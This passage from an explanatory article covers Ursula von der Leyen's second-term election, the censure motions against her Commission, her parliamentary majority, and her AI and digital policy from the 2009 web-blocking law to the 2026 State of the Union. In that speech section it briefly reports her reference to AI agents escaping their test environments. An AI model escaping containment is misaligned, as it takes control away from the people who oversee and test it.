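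The EPP won again, with 188 seats. Six leaders, two each from the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals, agreed on the top posts, and the European Council nominated her on 27 June. Twenty-five countries voted in favour. Hungary's Viktor Orbán, who had supported her in 2019, voted against, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni abstained. The European Council followed the lead-candidate principle, but most of its members already wanted the incumbent, so the 2024 nomination does not show that leaders would accept a lead candidate they disliked.

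Von der Leyen negotiated with five groups before the vote. In her political guidelines, she promised less paperwork for business and a commissioner for defence, both of which pleased the EPP. She also promised a commissioner for housing, which the Socialists had demanded. She told the Greens she would keep the Green Deal's targets and put a 90% cut in emissions by 2040 into law.

On 18 July, 401 members voted for her and 284 against, while 22 cast blank or invalid votes. With 719 sitting members, the threshold was 360, so she had 41 votes to spare. At least 28 members of the EPP, Socialist and liberal groups had said they would vote against her, so it is a coincidence that the three groups together also had 401 seats. Much of her margin came from the Greens, at least 39 of whom had declared their support. Without those 39, she would have had 362 votes.

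| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead candidate before the election | No | Yes, for the EPP |
| European Council | 27 for, 1 abstention | 25 for, 1 against, 1 abstention |
| Sitting members of Parliament | 747 | 719 |
| Votes needed | 374 | 360 |
| Votes for and against | 383 to 327 | 401 to 284 |
| Votes above the threshold | 9 | 41 |
| Vote on the College | 461 to 157, 89 abstentions | 370 to 282, 36 abstentions |

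She won more votes in Parliament in 2024 than in 2019, but her College of Commissioners won far fewer. She had more control over the College's composition than she had the first time. In September the French commissioner, Thierry Breton, resigned, accusing her of asking Macron to replace him. But only Bulgaria met her request that governments propose both a man and a woman.

She gave Raffaele Fitto, of Meloni's party, one of six executive vice-presidencies, the highest rank below her own. His party belongs to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP. Another executive vice-presidency, for digital policy, went to Henna Virkkunen of Finland. Socialists and Greens objected to Fitto's rank, and the EPP delayed approval of the Spanish socialist Teresa Ribera in return. The groups settled the dispute by approving both, and, unusually, every nominee passed.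 But many members disliked some part of the deal. On 27 November the College received 370 votes, 31 fewer than von der Leyen herself had won in July, and the lowest share for any Commission since Parliament gained this vote in 1993.

### Four motions of censure

Parliament can also remove a Commission during its term. One tenth of the members, currently 72, can table a motion of censure, and the vote is public. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission*, the motion needs two thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must come from a majority of all members. If it passes, the whole Commission must resign, because Parliament cannot dismiss the President alone. No motion has ever passed, although the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 when it faced likely defeat.

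Parliament voted on nine censure motions between 1979 and 2024 and on four in the next two years, according to *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study by the Swedish research institute SIEPS. RTÉ's *Von der Leyen's tightrope walk after failed censure moves* puts the earlier number at twelve, but its count starts before 1979. All four recent motions were against von der Leyen's second Commission.

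| Date | Proposed by | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Gheorghe Piperea (ECR) and others | 175 | 360 | 18 |
| 9 October 2025 | Patriots for Europe | 179 | 378 | 37 |
| 9 October 2025 | The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 |
| 22 January 2026 | Patriots for Europe | 165 | 390 | 10 |

Piperea, a Romanian nationalist, based his motion partly on the refusal to disclose the Pfizer messages. Von der Leyen replied in the debate that her handling of the pandemic had given all EU countries equal access to vaccines, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU's von der Leyen survives parliament confidence vote* (2025). The Left, in its *Motion of censure on the Commission*, accused the Commission of failures on the climate, social policy and international law. The group has only about 45 members, so most of the votes for its motion came from outside it. In its January motion, the far-right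 group Patriots for Europe attacked the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, which many farmers opposed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament kills censure motion against Commission over Mercosur deal* (2026).

None of the motions came close to passing. The most votes any received was 179, about half the number needed. Votes against a motion rose from 360 to 390 over six months, but they are a poor measure of confidence in her. Socialists, liberals and Greens made clear in July 2025 that they were rejecting a far-right initiative, not endorsing the President, according to The European Correspondent's *A president without a mandate*. CEPS's *This week’s motion of censure in the European Parliament* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, called the vote a "proxy war" over the EPP's growing cooperation with the far right. It noted that many centre-left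 members had withheld their support without breaking ranks. Few of them can have formally abstained, since there were only 18 abstentions, but more than 160 members did not vote. Of the 53 Greens, 33 voted against the motion and none for it, Euronews (2025) reported, even though the Commission was by then weakening environmental laws that von der Leyen had promised them she would protect.

The two-thirds majority needed to pass a censure motion gives her a great deal of protection. In July 2026 the EPP had 184 seats and the liberal group, Renew Europe, had 78. Together they held 36% of the seats in Parliament, enough to defeat a motion even if every other member voted for it.

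### The state of her majority

Passing laws is less certain. Together, the EPP, Socialists and Renew had 397 seats in July 2026, about 37 more than half, and their members often break ranks. On 21 January 2026, the day before the fourth censure vote, Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the Mercosur agreement. This was a defeat for von der Leyen, whose Commission had negotiated the agreement, signed in Paraguay four days earlier. The same day, members approved a €90 billion loan for Ukraine by 499 votes to 135.

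The EPP can also vote with the ECR and the Patriots. Together the three groups had 353 seats, just short of half, which is often enough because ordinary votes do not require a majority of all members. The EPP used right-wing votes in December 2025 to weaken rules on companies' environmental and social reporting, and again in June 2026 for a law on returning irregular migrants.

SIEPS examined 5,282 recorded votes from the first two years of the term and concluded that the EPP still worked mainly with the Socialists and Renew, often joined by the Greens, while the radical right was too divided to be a dependable partner. But the EPP had gained bargaining power, since it could now threaten to find its votes on the right. A count of all votes can understate the damage to the EPP's relations with its partners, because a few votes on contested laws may matter more to them than hundreds of routine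 ones.

In November 2026, the EPP, Socialists and Renew were negotiating a coalition for the second half of the parliamentary term, including a joint effort to re-elect Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, according to Euronews' *Socialists and liberals suspend coalition talks* (2026). On 25 November the EPP voted with the far right on a package to simplify environmental rules, and the other two groups suspended the talks. The disputed amendment called for a review of the EU's main laws protecting birds and natural habitats, according to Oren's article on the news site Nexus Europa, *EPP’s alliance with far-right groups deepens divisions in European Parliament* (2026).

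The Socialists and Renew want a guarantee that the EPP will stop relying on far-right votes. Weber, who still leads the EPP group, had ruled out an exclusive arrangement the day before the vote. He can refuse because his partners have no rival candidate to Metsola and because, without a deal, the Patriots, who have more seats than Renew, could claim some of Parliament's senior posts. Von der Leyen depends on the same three groups to pass her legislation, though the talks do not concern her own post. The groups have until 8 December to reach an agreement in principle, Oren reported, and one proposal would list in writing the policy areas in which the EPP would not use far-right support.

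## How AI and digital policy became part of her work

### Website blocks and a cyber command

Von der Leyen first tried to regulate the internet as family minister, when she campaigned from late 2008 to block websites that showed child abuse. Under her plan, the Federal Criminal Police Office would keep a secret list of such sites, and internet providers would redirect anyone who tried to open one to a page with a stop sign. She argued that many of the sites were on foreign servers that German police could not easily shut down, and that a block would disrupt the trade and keep casual users away. Several Scandinavian countries already used similar lists. According to Mache's thesis on the dispute, *Zensursula und negative Verantwortungsattribution*, the police office had helped to initiate the plan.

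Opponents doubted that blocks would work. Blätter (2009), a German political monthly, agreed that firm action was overdue but called blocking about the least suitable means. The images stayed on the server, and users could get round the block by changing a setting on their computers. Critics also objected on constitutional grounds. The police would decide in secret what to block, and critics thought this power lacked democratic control, as the OpenNet Initiative's *German government gives up Internet filter law* recounts. They feared that later governments would extend the list to other content. About 134,000 people signed an online petition against the plan, according to W&V's *Internetsperren sind vom Tisch*. Critics nicknamed the minister "Zensursula", from Zensur, the German word for censorship.

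The CDU, CSU and SPD passed the law on 18 June 2009, after adding a rule that the police must first try to have a site deleted. Von der Leyen presented it as a success in that summer's election campaign. Martin Haase, a linguist who analysed her speeches in *Leyen-Rhetorik* (2009), accused her of changing the subject and attacking her opponents personally instead of answering them.

The law came into force in February 2010, but by then the CDU and CSU were governing with the FDP, which opposed the blocks. EDRi's *German Internet blocking law to be withdrawn* (2011) reported that the new coalition had told the police to use only the provisions on deletion. In April 2011 the coalition agreed to drop the law, and the repeal cleared the Bundesrat that December, according to IRIS, a journal of media law. The justice minister, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger of the FDP, said that 93% of reported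 content was gone within two weeks and 99% within four. She had an interest in the result, but if the figures were right, blocking could have made a difference only in the first few weeks.

As defence minister, von der Leyen set up a cyber command in April 2017, bringing the Bundeswehr's specialists in computer networks, electronic warfare, reconnaissance and mapping under one headquarters in Bonn. The command runs and protects the armed forces' networks and can attack an opponent's during a military operation. Civilian networks remained the interior ministry's responsibility. Nearly all of the command's roughly 13,500 posts came from existing units, so at first the change was mainly organisational. In 2024 one of her successors, Boris Pistorius, made it a full service alongside the army, air force and navy.

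AI became a prominent part of her programme only in July 2019, when she was seeking Parliament's votes for the Commission presidency. Neither the blocking law nor the command was about AI.

### How a President steers without a portfolio

The other commissioners each have a field, such as trade or agriculture, and a department whose officials draft the laws. The President has no field, but the EU treaties allow her to set the guidelines within which the Commission works, assign posts and change them during the term. She sends each commissioner a mission letter with tasks and sometimes deadlines, and a commissioner must resign if she asks.

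She also controls the agenda of the College's weekly meetings. The College decides collectively, by majority if there is a vote, and the President has one vote like every other member. But a proposal normally reaches the College only after the Secretariat-General, the central department that reports to her, has coordinated the draft with the rest of the Commission. She can therefore start, speed up or delay a law without drafting it, but only until the Commission proposes it.

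In 2024 von der Leyen set out the main features of her agenda in the guidelines and mission letters, months before the new Commission drew up a work programme, as Table.Media's *What the Commission is planning for the first 100 days* (2024) noted. During the term, she announces new priorities in the State of the Union address, a speech to Parliament each September. The treaties do not require the address. It goes back to a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission, according to EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service.

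### The hundred-day promise

In her political guidelines, *A Union that strives for more* (2019), von der Leyen promised to "put forward legislation" on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. She also promised more investment in AI and a Digital Services Act with new rules for online platforms. She wrote that it might be too late for Europe to copy the largest cloud companies, but that it could still achieve "technological sovereignty" in some critical areas.

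The EU was already working on AI, but slowly and without plans for an early law. The Commission had published a strategy in April 2018 and had appointed a group of 52 outside experts. A year later the group issued voluntary ethics guidelines for companies. Maenpaa wrote in *#EUinTwo*, a February 2020 commentary from the consultancy FleishmanHillard, that the promise upended this approach and surprised industry, the Commission's own departments and even some incoming commissioners.

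It remains unclear who suggested the promise. Von der Leyen wrote that she had drawn on her talks with Parliament's political groups and on the European Council's strategic agenda. That agenda, which national leaders had adopted in June 2019, called for work on AI, including regulation, but set no deadline. Parliament had asked for legislation on robots and AI in 2017. AI was therefore an obvious subject for a candidate who needed Parliament's votes, but this does not explain why the deadline was 100 days.

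She then divided the work between two commissioners. Margrethe Vestager became executive vice-president for "a Europe fit for the digital age". In Vestager's mission letter, von der Leyen asked her to coordinate the European approach to AI and repeated the deadline. Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister who had run the technology company Atos, became commissioner for the internal market. Vestager outranked him, but most of the officials, including the department that would draft the law, reported to him.

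### From a white paper to the AI Act

The 100 days ended on 10 March 2020. Maenpaa observed that policymakers had gradually switched from speaking of "legislation" to a "legislative initiative". On 19 February, the Commission published a white paper, a document that sets out options for public comment. It suggested binding requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI and left most other uses to existing law.

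Von der Leyen had missed her own target, but the Commission said it had spent its first 100 days delivering the most important priorities in her guidelines. EU Reporter reprinted the Commission's account in *A Union that strives for more*.

The 100-day deadline had never been realistic. For major laws, the Commission's rules require an assessment of likely effects and usually a twelve-week public consultation, which alone would have taken 84 days. Companies also feared hasty rules for a technology that no law had yet defined. Maenpaa, whose firm advises businesses, called the promised legislation a "threat" that was no longer imminent.

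The consultation on the white paper brought 1,215 responses. In December 2020, a year after von der Leyen took office, the board that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments rejected the assessment for the AI law. It approved a thoroughly revised version the following March. If the analysis was still inadequate after a year, a law written in three months would have had very little analysis behind it. Still, the promise probably sped up the work. Before July 2019 the Commission had no timetable for a general law on AI, and afterwards Vestager and Breton had to produce one.

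The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nearly 17 months after von der Leyen took office. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and would ban a few, such as public authorities scoring citizens' behaviour. Systems used for purposes such as hiring or credit checks would have to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and most other uses would face no new obligations.

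Even this text soon needed major additions because it had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament and the governments were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on such models before reaching agreement in December 2023. In her State of the Union address in September 2023, von der Leyen quoted a warning by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks after Parliament elected her to a second term, and most of its obligations were due to apply in stages over the next three years.

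### Computing power and lighter rules

Her programme for the second term, *Europe's Choice* (2024), focused less on new restrictions on AI than on building and using it. She again set a 100-day deadline, this time for "AI factories" that would give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. She also promised a strategy for using AI in industry and public services, and a European research council for AI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

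This time she met the deadline easily. The EU selected the first seven sites on 10 December 2024, ten days into the new term. She had chosen a safer promise, because the EU had changed the rules of its supercomputing programme to allow such centres before she published the guidelines. She had also promised only to start a programme, and the sites still had to buy and install much of the equipment after they were selected.

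Virkkunen's full title was executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. She took over Vestager's coordinating role and the digital department that had reported to Breton. In her mission letter, von der Leyen told her to carry out the AI promises and to propose a Cloud and AI Development Act that would increase Europe's computing capacity. The word "sovereignty" in the title reflected the new emphasis on relying less on foreign, chiefly American, technology companies.

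Von der Leyen made the largest announcement herself at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where she said the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI. This included €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train the most advanced models. But companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total, and the EU's initial contribution came from existing programmes. In her State of the Union address that September, she called European AI essential to the continent's future independence.

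Meanwhile the Commission began to loosen the rules of her first term. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a bill on liability for harm caused by AI, which it had proposed in 2022. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply in August 2026, as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The Commission argued that companies could not comply in time because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that spell out what the requirements mean in practice.

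In 2026, Parliament and the governments accepted the delay and set new dates of December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission had wanted the rules to apply earlier if the standards were ready, but the legislators preferred the certainty of fixed dates. They also added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

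The package fitted into a much wider effort to reduce regulation, although the missing standards were a real problem and a delay does not repeal anything. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen put the administrative savings from twelve such omnibus proposals at about €17 billion a year. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, accused the Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Vranken and several other specialists on how her digital policy had changed.

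Some of them also thought she had achieved little on sovereignty. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said the EU took sovereignty more seriously than ever but had not effectively reduced its dependence. Margarida Silva of the research centre SOMO considered the Cloud and AI Development Act the most important step of the past year. The act, which the Commission had published late, was meant to triple the EU's computing capacity.

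### The AI labs and the industrial envoy, 2026

In the 2026 address, on 16 September, von der Leyen warned that the most advanced models could make hacking possible on an unprecedented scale, and she referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments. She was especially concerned about what she called "self-recursive" models, which help to build more capable successors to themselves. She told Parliament that the heads of the leading companies had said it was time to slow down on these models, and that if the developers were clear about that, "then we should be too".

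She proposed inviting the main frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, to talks. According to the Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the Commission will bring them together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also announced closer work with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing models and on early warning of dangers.

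The phrase "pace the frontier" came from Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who had published an essay four days earlier. Amodei had urged rival labs to slow the growth of their models' abilities and let outside evaluators work inside the companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gave labs a reason to build safe systems. Von der Leyen did not say when the meeting would be or which companies she would invite, and set no conditions for them.

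Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the President's directness. But he said she had not proposed clear red lines, independent evaluation of the strongest systems, or a plan for what Europe would do if a developer could not show that a system would stay under human control.

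Members of Parliament also had doubts. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The EU still has some leverage over these developers because they want to sell in its market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

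These powers are less suited to pacing AI development, however, because the Act deals mainly with models that companies put on the European market and exempts much research and testing before that point. A lab in California could use an unreleased model to build a stronger one for months before European regulators had clear authority over it. Von der Leyen therefore has to rely largely on companies to cooperate in the part of AI development that she described as most dangerous.

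In the same speech she said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to draw "the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025. It departs less from her 2019 guidelines, in which she had already accepted that Europe would not lead everywhere. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface agreed that Europe need not win the race for ever larger models, but warned that it needs enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any lead in applying them. The other part of the speech depends on that expertise too, since officials will need it to test frontier models.

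Von der Leyen also announced an EU Kids Act, which the Commission proposed the next day. It would bar children under 13 from social media and allow those between 13 and 15 only limited accounts that their parents set up and supervise. Platforms would have to prove they are safe for children, and the rules would also cover AI chatbots.

For industry, she promised initiatives in November for fields where Europe has valuable data, including health, transport, farming and advanced manufacturing. On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-head of the software company SAP, presented his report to her in Brussels. It had been due in March, but the timetable changed because AI was progressing so quickly, according to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026).

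Snabe's blueprint sets out ten measures up to 2030 and six priority sectors (Gaveas, *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, 2026). Snabe wants Europe to lead in transforming the industries where AI has the most potential (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). EU laws usually take longer than that to negotiate, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

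The blueprint is not binding, and von der Leyen can carry out only part of it through the Commission. She can ask Virkkunen and other commissioners to draft bills and direct some EU money towards the priority sectors. But Snabe also proposes changes to taxation and the welfare state, which national governments mainly control.
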